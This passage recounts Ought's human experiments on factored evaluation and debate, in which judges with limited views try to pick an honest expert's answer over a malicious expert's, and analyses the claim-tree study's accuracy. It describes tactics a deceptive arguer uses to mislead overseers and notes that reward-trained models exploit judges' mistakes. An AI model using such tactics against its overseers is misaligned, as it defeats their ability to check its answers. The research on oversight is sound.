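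Goldhaber did not think the experiment was much evidence about factored cognition either, since the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the failures. Others later cited it as evidence against splitting up problems. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had predicted trouble before anyone played. By December 2018, Ought had switched to relays with small teams, so that players could practise together and learn to trust each other's code. It later decided not to continue the relay.

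## Choosing between an honest and a deceptive expert (2019)

In March 2019, Ought's participants began splitting up the work of deciding which of two finished answers was better, instead of the work of answering a question themselves. Ought called the new approach *factored evaluation* and the old one *factored generation*, and kept "factored cognition" as the name for both.

Ought's October 2019 progress update explains the difference with a simple task. In factored generation, a participant lists all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and chooses the better one.

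### Why Ought switched

One of Ought's four reasons was that experts, human or machine, can already answer many questions well, and that there is no point in rebuilding their answers from small pieces. Ought particularly wanted to use machine-learning systems that learn to answer questions directly. The slow reading sessions in Mosaic support this argument, but they also produced a record of small steps in ordinary language, which anyone could inspect. An expert who supplies only an answer leaves no such record, so safety depends entirely on the evaluation.

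Ought also argued that checking is often easier than producing. You can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits in 27 groups of nine cells. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a larger example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. It is much harder to see whether the site leaks passwords, especially if one of the engineers wanted it to. Checking becomes easy again if someone points to the faulty line, because the checker then has to confirm only one flaw. Factored evaluation relies on this kind of help because a judge who cannot read the text needs one expert to point out the other's errors.

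Ought also switched to factored evaluation because factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. Ought could have let oracles summarise whole branches and let adversaries choose which branches to open, where adversaries would win by finding a case where splitting failed. That would already have been close to factored evaluation. Tree size turned out to be a weak reason to switch, because the factored evaluation trees also grew too large.

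The last reason was that factored generation gives a model examples to imitate in training, but a model that cannot imitate them exactly also needs to know which of its imperfect attempts are better. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog, illustrates the problem with a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and knocks the pile over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. If the robot is judged by how often it does the same thing as the person, it does best by knocking the blocks over every time, because that matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

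Rewarding the robot for stacked blocks solves its problem, and Ought wanted factored evaluation to reward good answers in a similar way. But a model that learns from rewards will also learn to exploit any mistake the judges make regularly. Christiano thought falling back on rewards was sensible, but he remained interested in repairing imitation to avoid some of the problems with rewards.

The need for a reward also doesn't show that people should produce it by splitting up the evaluation. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a method that instead rewards answers for how well they help predict one another, without needing to know which are correct. In one test, this restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the model producing the rewards was about 60 times smaller.

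### How the game worked

In a typical game, the question was what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thought of an album. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, read the whole review and each wrote an answer. A judge had to pick the honest answer without knowing who wrote which, and could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review.

The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge with the same limits decided which answer was honest. That judge could also ask questions, which went to further judges. A branch of questions ended when a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

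The malicious expert could lie about everything except quotations. The software guaranteed that every quotation appeared in the review at the position the expert gave. Irving and colleagues had explained in 2018 that a debate needs a rule like this because two people cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin.

In a talk in June 2019, Stuhlmüller described the experts' instructions. Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and honest as possible. The malicious expert had to write an answer that seemed plausible but would be clearly wrong to anyone who read the whole text. Ought rewarded the malicious expert for tricking the judge. It did not yet reward the honest expert, and relied on participants to do the right thing.

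With a real AI system, nobody would know in advance whether an expert was honest. Irving and colleagues argued that if the honest side can beat *any* liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play as well as possible will become honest. But people cannot try every lie. Rohin Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, that Ought therefore gave the malicious expert many advantages over the honest one, to imitate a very powerful liar.

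Ought hoped to start from questions that anyone can judge and build up to questions that nobody can judge directly. If judges reliably pick the right answers to easy questions, experts who want to win have to answer those truthfully. Judges can then rely on those answers when they decide slightly harder questions, and so on. One of Stuhlmüller's examples was whether Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp, could have worked. The experts ended up arguing over what a television programme had concluded after building a small boat from the same material. One expert quoted a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quoted the presenters doubting that it would work for an aircraft carrier. A judge who knew nothing about the project could see which quotation answered the question.

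The experts' advantage in these games was that they had read something the judge had not. This is easier to overcome than a gap in understanding, because one sentence from a review can settle a question about it, while an expert in physics may rely on concepts that take years to learn. Stuhlmüller planned to widen the gap later using, for example, experts who had read a whole book, could search Google or knew a field such as physics.

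### An invented example

The review, the questions and the answers below are invented. Each row shows what one judge has to decide.

| Judge | Question | Honest expert | Malicious expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | What does the author think of the album? | The arrangements are lovely but the songs are weak. | It is a beautiful record that gets better each time. |
| Ben | What is the strongest evidence that the author is disappointed? | "It took me four listens to notice that there are no songs underneath them." | There is no strong evidence. The author only finds the album a little long. |
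| Carla | What does "them" mean in that sentence? | The arrangements. The sentence just before it is "The band has never recorded lovelier arrangements." | The spoken interludes. The author writes earlier, "The interludes drift past." |

Anna cannot tell which answer is right, so she asks about evidence of disappointment. Ben receives her question and the experts' two replies. He knows that the quotation is real but not whether the author is complaining about the whole album or only part of it, so he asks what "them" refers to. Carla sees that the sentence about arrangements comes immediately before the one with "them", and chooses the honest answer without asking anything. Ben and Anna can then choose the honest answer too, although none of the three has read the review.

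If Carla had misread the positions of the quotations and chosen the interludes, Ben would have had good reason to dismiss the complaint as minor. Anna would then have heard that there was no strong evidence of disappointment and would probably have picked the malicious answer, even though she and Ben would both have reasoned correctly from what they knew.

### No reliable success yet

According to Ought, by October 2019 more than 60 paid contractors were participating in the experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought was therefore collecting more work each week than it had in the whole second half of 2018.

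Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, even for reading questions. The update did not give the share of games in which judges chose the honest answer. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so readers can't tell how much the questioning helped without that number.

Stuhlmüller had said in June that it took about six months to reach this design, and that he hoped for fairly conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within about a year. Shah considered the work clear progress but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

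### Strategies for judges

Ought had designed the experiments as a game because it expected good ways of questioning the experts to emerge as more people tried to win. But many of the participants' strategies depended on the game's rules or on features of Pitchfork reviews. Ought wanted strategies that would also work for open-ended questions on other subjects. Its own staff also struggled to devise these, and concluded that a few people would have to concentrate on the problem, preferably people who knew some probability and logic.

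The update lists four strategies, none of which Ought considered sufficient alone. In *Claim Validation*, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into claims. The experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In the invented example, both answers praise how the album sounds, so Anna could spend all her questions on the songs.

In Liam Donovan's *Malicious Credences*, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts of the answers are probably misleading, and what evidence would help the judge most. A malicious expert will lie about the probabilities too, so these estimates are useful only if another judge can catch the lie.

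Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to compare the answers, and then following it. The malicious expert in the example might propose counting the compliments in the review. Another judge could tell that this procedure is bad without knowing anything about the album. For harder questions, though, choosing between two procedures may be as difficult as choosing between the original answers.

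Saunders's *Factored Justification* and a similar strategy by Mati Roy, *Factored Explanation*, require both experts to set out their whole argument at the start in a standard format. Judges then check both arguments. This prevents the malicious expert from changing the story later, a particular danger when judges work in isolation. Otherwise, the expert could tell Carla that "them" means the interludes and tell another judge that it means the lyrics, and neither would notice the contradiction.

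Such a commitment made a difference in the experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues. Accuracy was 88.9% when the liar had to choose one false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could switch between false digits during the game. Ought (2020) later tested judges on single steps of arguments that experts had written out beforehand.

### The two-month tree

If a judge asks six questions and each of the six judges below does the same, the tree has 42 subquestions, and another layer adds 216.

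Ought described an extreme case in which a tree had 42 subquestions and was still unfinished after more than two months. By then, 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments, about 4.6 per subquestion. This is unsurprising because each subquestion needs two expert answers and a judge, and a judge who asks a further question has to come back when the answer is ready. With so few participants, some people probably judged several parts of the same tree, so isolation was imperfect here too.

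Ought could not tell from an unfinished tree whether a strategy leads to the right answer, so it introduced a version of the game called *Most Interesting Branch*. The honest and malicious experts agree on a single path down the tree and explore only that, yielding to each other's answers everywhere else. A tree with three full layers would have 258 subquestions, but a single path through it has only three.

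The idea comes from debate, which also relies on a single well-chosen line of argument. Irving and colleagues warned that a much stronger side may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Ought's human experts varied in skill. If the honest expert fails to notice the weakest point of a false answer, the path will probably not go through that point, and no judge will see it.

The two experts also want to follow different branches, the honest one where a lie is easiest to expose and the malicious one where the judge is most likely to make a mistake. Ought could ask its participants to agree on an interesting branch, but an AI system trained to win would have no incentive to cooperate. The rules would have to determine who chooses, and the result might depend heavily on that choice.

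Following only one branch also makes it harder to weigh many pieces of weak evidence. Suppose a reviewer never states an overall opinion but makes ten slightly unfavourable remarks. Each remark alone is compatible with liking the album. Irving and colleagues suggested that one side could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part. They thought this would work perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but did not know whether it would work in general. A full tree would let judges examine all ten remarks separately, although someone at the top would still have to combine them.

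### Avoidable mistakes

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text and chose the wrong answer. The malicious expert could then win without having found a real weakness in the method. In a large tree, even rare mistakes can be a serious problem. Suppose that a tree contains $N$ decisions, that each judge makes a mistake with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that one mistake anywhere spoils the result. The chance of the right answer at the top is then

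$$(1-p)^N.$$

With 42 subquestions and the main question, $N$ is 43. If judges are wrong on 5% of questions, they get the whole tree right only 11% of the time.

Ought planned to remedy this with ensembling, where several people decide the same question and then vote. With three judges for each decision, the majority would be wrong 0.7% of the time, and the tree would give the right answer 73% of the time.

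The calculation overstates the harm from mistakes, since many mistakes in a real tree would not affect the final choice. It also overstates the benefit of voting, because three people may all make the same mistake if the malicious expert has found a lie that fools most readers. Voting triples the judges' work too, in trees that were already too large to finish.

### Splitting questions with GPT-2

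In 2019, Saunders led a side project to find out how soon machine-learning systems could take over the participants' work. He and his colleagues used GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI.

One test used Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that usually take several steps to answer. One question asks where the river that originates in Shannon Pot ends, which requires identifying the river and then finding where it ends. GPT-2 wrote the subquestions, and the system searched Google for the answers and combined them. The system answered about 30% of the questions correctly. The update includes no comparison with searching for each original question directly, so it is unclear how much splitting the questions helped.

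They also collected questions that require a numerical estimate, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis*. A person had split this into the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, with the first to be divided by the second. GPT-2 could learn from the examples only if they were in a highly structured format like this. On questions set aside for testing, its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time.

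This measure has the same problem as the example of the robot with the blocks. Dividing the frog's mass by the mass of one cell would work just as well, but it would not match the human steps. The 15% therefore measures how well GPT-2 imitated people, and GPT-2 may have found other usable ways to split the questions.

Ought also wanted to estimate how much human data it would need. Hestness and colleagues had found in 2017 that each halving of a model's error tends to require multiplying the training data by the same factor, $k$. If $k$ is 10, halving the error takes ten times as much data, and halving it again takes a hundred times the original amount. Ought found the same pattern on small tasks that involved splitting questions. It estimated $k$ for different kinds of estimation question, which helped it choose the structured format.

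Ought said the results on both sets of questions were weak initial evidence that training general language models to split up questions might be promising. By August 2022, Ought was describing the AI research assistant Elicit as an implementation of factored cognition.

### A review board and smaller tests

By October 2019, Ought had set up a board of ten academics to review its experiments, with professors from Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley, the University of California San Diego, the Australian National University and the Wharton business school. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had called for this kind of collaboration earlier that year. Ought hoped the board would make its experiments more rigorous and bring its research to more people. The experiments had already been running in their new form for about seven months, so the board's advice could mostly affect later work.

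Ought now planned to have its own staff devise the strategies and participants carry them out. It would start with single-layer trees and add layers only once the simpler trees worked. That way, it could find out whether judges could evaluate one step of an argument before asking them to rely on dozens.

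## Checking arguments one step at a time (late 2019 to January 2020)

In late 2019, Ought ran the smaller test it had planned, in which each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the other steps. Ought published the study, its most quantitative, in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Evans (2020) wrote in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the study aimed to find out whether iterated amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. It used only human participants and no machine learning.

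In the earlier game with an honest and a malicious expert, judges made up their own questions, and one tree was still unfinished after two months. This time an expert wrote the whole argument beforehand, as in Saunders's Factored Justification strategy, so every tree had a fixed size. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) had promised "robust guarantees at each step along the way", but the experiment tested one-layer and two-layer arguments together, before anyone knew whether one layer worked.

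### Claim trees

In each trial, an expert read all of a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a *root claim* about it, for example that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then made the best case for it even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that undermined the steps of the argument. These *rebuttals* might show that the review did not support a claim, or that the first expert had quoted something out of context. The second expert could only provide quotations, without explaining what they were supposed to show.

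Ought prepared three versions of each argument:

- At depth 0, a judge saw the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, a judge saw the root claim, quotations supporting it and rebuttal quotations.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. Different judges checked the different steps, again with rebuttals.

One of the depth-2 arguments, slightly reworded from Ought's simplified version, went like this:

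- The reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached the whole world although China banned the film.
  - The reviewer emphasises what the film says politically about Chinese history.
  - The reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
  - The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
  - The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

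This argument has five steps. Four judges could each take one subclaim and decide how likely it was, given its quotations. A fifth would see the root claim and the four subclaims, assume the subclaims were true, and decide how likely the root claim was. Every judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a short written explanation. None of them saw the review. Ought's judges saw less than they would have in debate as Irving and colleagues had proposed it, where the judge normally reads the entire exchange before picking a winner.

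A depth-1 judge saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals, selected by people with opposite aims. For the longest reviews, which ran to about 5,000 characters, this was about 8% of the text.

Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews. It based most of the analysis on the 49 trees with at least four judgments of every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones.

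| Version | Steps | Judgments | Judgments per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 49 | 826 | 16.9 |
| Depth 1 | 49 | 344 | 7.0 |
| Depth 2 | 207 | 1,552 | 7.5 |

The total is 2,722 judgments. (Ought printed 18.86 judgments per step for depth 0, but 826 divided by 49 is 16.9.)

### Combining the judgments

Ought needed a rule that turned dozens of probabilities into one verdict on the root claim. It combined the judgments in two stages.

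The first stage is ensembling, in which Ought took a chosen percentile of the judgments of each step instead of holding a vote. In its example, four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The 25th percentile lies three quarters of the way from the lowest answer to the second lowest, at 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 17.5%. A low percentile gives most weight to the most sceptical judges.

The second stage compares every step with a threshold. Write $q_p(s)$ for the $p$-th percentile of the judgments of step $s$, and $t$ for the threshold. The tree passes, and the method classifies the root claim as true, only if

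$$\min_{s} \; q_p(s) > t.$$

If a single step falls short, the method classifies the root claim as false. Ought called this "weakest-link" semantics.

The choice of $p$ and $t$ makes a big difference when judges disagree. Take an invented step with the judgments 20%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Ought reported results for three settings at depth 2, and this step would get a different treatment under each:

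- With the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, the combined judgment is 21.6%, and the step fails.
- With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the combined judgment is 60%, and the step passes.
- With the 50th percentile and a threshold of 75%, the combined judgment is 70%, and the step fails again.

The weakest-link rule also makes it harder for true claims to pass as arguments get longer, because mistakes accumulate as they did in the Pitchfork trees. For example, if each sound step had a 90% chance of passing (a made-up figure), independently of the others, a true claim would pass 66% of the time with four steps ($0.9^4$) and 59% of the time with five. For a true claim with five steps to pass 90% of the time, each step would need about a 98% chance of passing. Splitting an argument therefore helps true claims only if it makes the steps much easier to judge.

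False claims also fail more often in longer arguments, partly because judges sometimes reject sound steps. Suppose a false claim rests on one unsound step, which judges accept 40% of the time. With no other steps, the claim also passes 40% of the time, but with four sound steps added, it passes 26% of the time. The unsound step is no easier to spot in the longer argument, so the extra rejections all come from judges wrongly doubting a sound step. Ought scored whether the method got the root claim right, so it counted a false claim rejected for the wrong reason as a success.

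### Accuracy at each depth

The depth-0 version was a control to test whether judges could guess from general knowledge what a critic was likely to think. If they could, they would do well without any argument, and good results at greater depth would mean little. The SAT sessions in 2018 had no such control. Here the median judgment at depth 0 was 50% for both true and false claims. When participants had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Coin flips would get about 25 right, and chance could easily produce a result as low as 20.

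Ought measured *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true; *recall*, the share of true claims that the method accepts; and *accuracy*, the share of all claims that the method classifies correctly. Ought cared most about precision. This makes sense for AI oversight, because accepting false claims would reward a system for arguing convincingly for something untrue, whereas rejecting some true claims mostly wastes good work.

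For each depth, Ought looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

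The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, but those for depth 2 add up to 49, so Ought seems to have kept the two incomplete trees in part of this comparison.

A method that rejected every claim would have an accuracy of 0.51, because it would be right about all the false ones. Compared with that baseline, the depth-2 trees got nine more claims right out of 49, and the depth-1 trees got seven more right out of 51. At both depths, more than half of the true claims still failed.

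The precision of 0.91 also depends on judges having accepted only one false claim. If they had accepted three, precision would have been 0.77, below Ought's target. Precision depends on the proportion of claims that are true, which was half in this study. If only one in ten had been true and judges had behaved the same way, just over half of the accepted claims would have been true.

The study did not show a significant difference in accuracy between depth 1 and depth 2, as Ought acknowledged. The depth-2 trees got 34 claims right, and would have got about 32 right if they had been only as accurate as the depth-1 trees. This is disappointing for factored cognition, because depth 1, where one judge reads some quotations and decides, involves almost no factoring. The hypothesis depends on people doing better when they divide an argument further, and the depth-2 results are only weak evidence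 of that.

The weakest steps give the clearest sign that the judges could tell good arguments from bad ones. Using the 25th percentile, Ought found nine trees with false root claims in which some step fell below 25%, and only one such tree with a true root claim. If true and false claims did not differ, a gap that large in the same direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Ought also chose this threshold after seeing the data, but 25% is at least a round number and was not picked by searching for the best result. A method that rejected only these ten trees would still have accepted 16 of the 25 false claims.

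### Settings chosen after the fact

Ought searched for the best percentile and threshold on the same trees it then scored. There were nearly 10,000 combinations at each depth (99 percentiles times 99 thresholds). Most give similar verdicts, but the best one will still look better on these trees than it would on new ones. Ought had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but found it unhelpful because the set-up had changed too much.

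Judges at depth 0 were guessing, yet the search still found a setting with perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55. The search alone can therefore produce high precision, at least when the method accepts hardly anything. It did not raise accuracy to 0.65 or 0.69, which suggests that some of the improvement at depths 1 and 2 was real. However, depth 0 is only one comparison, and the judgments there may have given the search less room to improve the results.

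Medical researchers know this problem well from screening tests. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured it by pooling 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treating the pool as a whole population. The best cutoff in that population was a score of 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people each and chose the best cutoff separately in each sample. The chosen cutoffs ranged from 2 to 21, and the samples overstated the test's sensitivity (the same thing as recall) by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The overstatement shrank to 1.8 points with samples of 1,000 people, and it almost disappeared when the researchers fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance.

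The smallest of these samples had twice as many people as Ought had trees, and Ought tuned two numbers instead of one. The 6.4-point figure doesn't apply directly to Ought's results, because Ought searched for a different optimum in a different kind of data. But a bias of similar size would be larger than the gap in accuracy between depth 1 and depth 2.

At depth 2, Ought also reported how the results changed under the three settings from the example above.

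| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The last setting accepts a claim when the typical judge is fairly confident in every step. It classified 27 of the 49 claims correctly, two more than rejecting every claim would have. Ought called the method "brittle" and found that settings with high precision and accuracy were rare.

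The best setting is odd because it effectively let any one participant reject a tree. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest judgment. A depth-2 tree had about 32 judgments in total, so it passed only if practically none was below 23%. The verdict therefore depended on how many people judged a tree, since each additional judge was another chance of rejection. Ought did not hold this number constant. Some steps had exactly four judgments and others had more.

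### Why the judges disagreed

A veto worked best because judges were too willing to believe what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false. If Ought had used the average to decide each step, more false claims would have passed. Judges still gave true claims higher probabilities than false ones. They all agreed that some true claims were obviously true, but no false claim seemed obviously false to all of them. The experts who wrote the false claims thought them much more obviously false than the judges did.

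This is perhaps unsurprising, because the judge saw quotations that someone had picked to make the claim look true, and the only reply to them was another quotation, with no explanation of why it mattered.

Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional mistakes, but judges disagreed much more widely than that, often landing on opposite sides of 50% about the same step. Adding judges gives a better estimate of what people think on average, but here people tended to accept false claims. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough to the participants and proposed starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

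### False claims that passed

To find out what went wrong, Ought read through the trees that were misclassified using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that had passed, and listed reasons covering nine different trees. But the rates it reported for the same setting imply eight. With 12 of the 24 true claims accepted, eight false positives give a precision of 12/20, or 0.60, and an accuracy of 29/49, or 0.59, which match the reported figures. Nine would give 0.57 for both. A tree whose weakest step came out at exactly 50% could explain the difference, since whether it passed would depend on how the program treated ties. One tree is 2% of the sample, but the difference hardly affects the conclusions.

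In eight of the nine trees, judges did not notice that a piece of evidence was missing. A step was too complex in eight trees, and seven trees had both problems. Less often, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative (three trees), the root claim may not have been false (three), or the second expert had chosen poor rebuttals (two).

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as being about "slumming brats", so someone who read only the quotations would reasonably picture teenagers. The full review shows that the reviewer was mocking immature adults in their twenties. One of the group, for instance, is a college graduate.

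Ought put this in terms of probability. Let $S$ be the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text. In trees like this one,

$$P(S \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(S \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

The quotation makes the claim likely, but the rest of the text makes it very unlikely. To refute the claim, the second expert needed a passage of at most 200 characters that showed this as clearly as the whole text did. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases, the relevant hints were scattered across the review, so no short quotation could restore the context.

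Given those quotations, the judge in this example was right to answer "probably high-school students", and a cleverer or more careful judge would have given the same answer. Better training and more ensembling therefore cannot fix errors of this kind. The second expert has to be able to say "these are adults" and support it with several quotations that other judges can check. Ought proposed this change for future experiments, making each rebuttal a claim with its own evidence and rebuttals.

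The argument about the film banned in China failed differently. The four subclaims appear to support the root claim, but they leave out whether the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*. The reviewer talks about the film's politics, describes the political controversy and is excited that the film is spreading, but the excitement is about people seeing the film's artistic treatment of history.

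Here the judges of the top step had everything they needed to spot the gap, but most missed it. The second expert could see the gap but could not point to it, because a review contains no sentences about what an argument leaves out. A quotation praising the film's artistry might have hinted at the gap, but it would not have proved anything, since a reviewer can be glad about both.

The weakest-link rule did not help either, because all four subclaims could be true and rightly pass. The verdict therefore depended entirely on how a handful of people read the top step. Each judge had to keep four sentences in mind, compare them with a fifth and notice a shift in meaning. Ought conceded that many steps still required this sort of subtle reading, although factored cognition is meant to make each step easy. It proposed splitting such steps further, which would require larger trees.

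### True claims that failed

Twelve true claims failed under the same setting, and Ought listed reasons for only 11 of them. In eight of the 12, the experts had made mistakes when building the argument. They had chosen evidence that was not clear enough, worded a claim badly, or made a subclaim more specific than it had to be. An expert might, for example, support "the reviewer liked the acting" with the overly specific subclaim "the reviewer thought the lead gave the best performance of the year". If the quotation only calls the performance superb, judges will reject the subclaim, and under the weakest-link rule the true root claim will fail too.

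In six trees, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. Ought's example is a paragraph from a review of a film whose main character, Ruth, puts up with other people's rudeness until she snaps. The reviewer describes an old racist at the nursing home where Ruth works, a driver whose truck belches smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the book she is reading. No sentence says the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. An expert trying to show this in 200 characters can fit about one of the incidents, which on its own only describes a scene.

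The same difficulty, weak evidence that adds up, had already come up in the Pitchfork game. Ought expected larger trees to help, but a judge who sees only a summary of each incident may miss an effect that depends on the writing itself.

### Doubts about the right answers

Eight of the 21 apparent errors may not have been errors. One expert's opinion, held with at least 90% confidence, determined whether each claim was labeled true or false. When Ought looked again, it found that three of the claims labeled false that had passed were not necessarily false, and that it was unclear whether five of the claims labeled true that had failed were actually true.

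Leaving out those eight trees would raise accuracy at this setting from 0.59 to roughly 0.7, but that would be unfair because Ought searched for doubtful claims only among the errors. The method probably classified some other doubtful claims correctly by luck. It would be fairer to have several people check every root claim before anyone builds an argument for it, as Ought recommended for the future.

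Shah, who summarised the study in the Alignment Newsletter in February 2020, did not draw strong conclusions from the low accuracy at depth 2. He thought it could well be specific to film reviews, and that the method might do better on questions with clearer answers. The doubtful root claims support this view. Yet Ought had set out to help with open-ended questions, on which capable people often disagree, and the method would be less useful for these if it worked only where answers are clear.

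### The claims and the participants

Ought listed further flaws in an appendix and asked readers to interpret the results with caution.

Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote the claims, and the same person wrote both a claim and the argument for it. Their instructions were to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support best. The claims also had to stay close to the text, because a small tree cannot support a long chain of inference. For these reasons, Ought did not believe that the results apply to a broad range of claims. It took some comfort in the mediocre performance, which suggested that the staff had not happened to choose unusually convenient claims. The instruction also makes the comparison between depths look worse for factoring, because it should have favored depth 2 over depth 1, yet depth 2 did better by only about two trees.

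Another small advantage of depth 2 was that judges of the top step could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, compared with 200 of each at depth 1. Some of the extra characters were standard phrases that carried no information, so the real difference was smaller. Still, if depth 2 had clearly done better, it would have been hard to tell whether the extra steps or the extra text was the cause.

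Nobody checked whether the experts were equally good at arguing for true and for false claims. Untrained people may be poor at making false claims convincing, which would make the method seem better at catching falsehoods than it is. Irving and Askell had raised the same worry about debates in which the people assigned to lie are bad at it.

The judges were not fully isolated from one another's steps, because Ought had a limited pool of participants and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought called this carrying over of knowledge "information contamination". Where it could, it avoided assigning people to the same tree more than once. It also asked participants whether they had been contaminated and discarded their judgments if they said yes. Each participant saw either the depth-1 or the depth-2 version of a tree, but not both. These measures depended partly on people noticing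 and admitting what they remembered. The judges were probably still better isolated than participants in the 2018 reading sessions, where at most ten people shared a chat.

Ought did not preregister the study, so it had not publicly committed to its methods of analysis before collecting the data. Besides choosing the percentile and threshold, it adjusted the judges' instructions in response to feedback, but it did not think these adjustments had meaningfully changed the results. It also collected extra judgments for some steps, partly to give participants a steady supply of work. Ought published every tree, judgment and explanation, so anyone could try their own rule on the same data.

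### Deeper trees

Ought wanted accuracy to improve with depth. It hoped people could settle more claims with a depth-5 tree than with a depth-2 tree, and would one day use the method on whole collections of books.

The study's depth-2 trees had about 3.2 subclaims per root claim. If every subclaim in a depth-5 tree rested on 3.2 others, the tree would have about 150 steps. At 7.5 judgments per step, one tree would need over 1,100 judgments, about 40% of what Ought collected for the entire study. Under the weakest-link rule, each sound step would have to pass more than 99.9% of the time for a true claim to pass 90% of the time. The study's judges disagreed so much that nearly every true claim would fail.

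A different rule might avoid this, such as letting the experts choose a single branch to examine, as in the Most Interesting Branch game, or letting an argument survive the loss of a minor subclaim. A deeper tree could also have much simpler steps, on which judges rarely disagree. Ought thought one of the most interesting next tasks was to find out where judgments at depth 1 differ from those at greater depths. But it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, before publishing these results.

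## From human experiments to the Elicit research assistant (2020 to 2026)

Ought never ran the follow-up experiments it had recommended alongside the claim-tree results in January 2020. Later in 2020, it announced new donations and still described its work as "mostly with human experts", but by the end of the year it had released a forecasting tool called Elicit. In 2021 it turned Elicit into an assistant for reading scientific papers.

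### A tool for forecasters

Elicit began as a tool for *judgmental forecasting*, which relies on people's beliefs because there is too little data for a statistical model. One example in Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) is whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling, if President Trump nominated another justice. Alex Beal had split this question into smaller ones and put a probability on each.

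In 2020 the user still did nearly all of this thinking. Elicit stored notes and turned rough beliefs into a probability distribution. Suppose someone thinks a software project has a 30% chance of finishing within 10 weeks and a 60% chance of finishing within 20. Elicit would draw a curve that fits both beliefs and show what they imply, such as a 40% chance that the project takes more than 20 weeks. If 40% looked too high, the user could change the entries. The entries could contradict each other, because Ought had designed Elicit to find the distribution that fit them as closely as possible.

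The outcome of a forecast, like that of the transit system in Christiano's 2018 paper, often arrives too late to train on. Ought argued that models trained to imitate people would probably not do much better than people, and that learning from rewards requires faster feedback than long-term forecasts can give. Doing better would probably take something like factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, which Ought still called "unproven". It planned for language models to suggest single factors at first and eventually a full breakdown of the question. Users would accept or reject each part, much as the judges in 2019 had evaluated other people's work.

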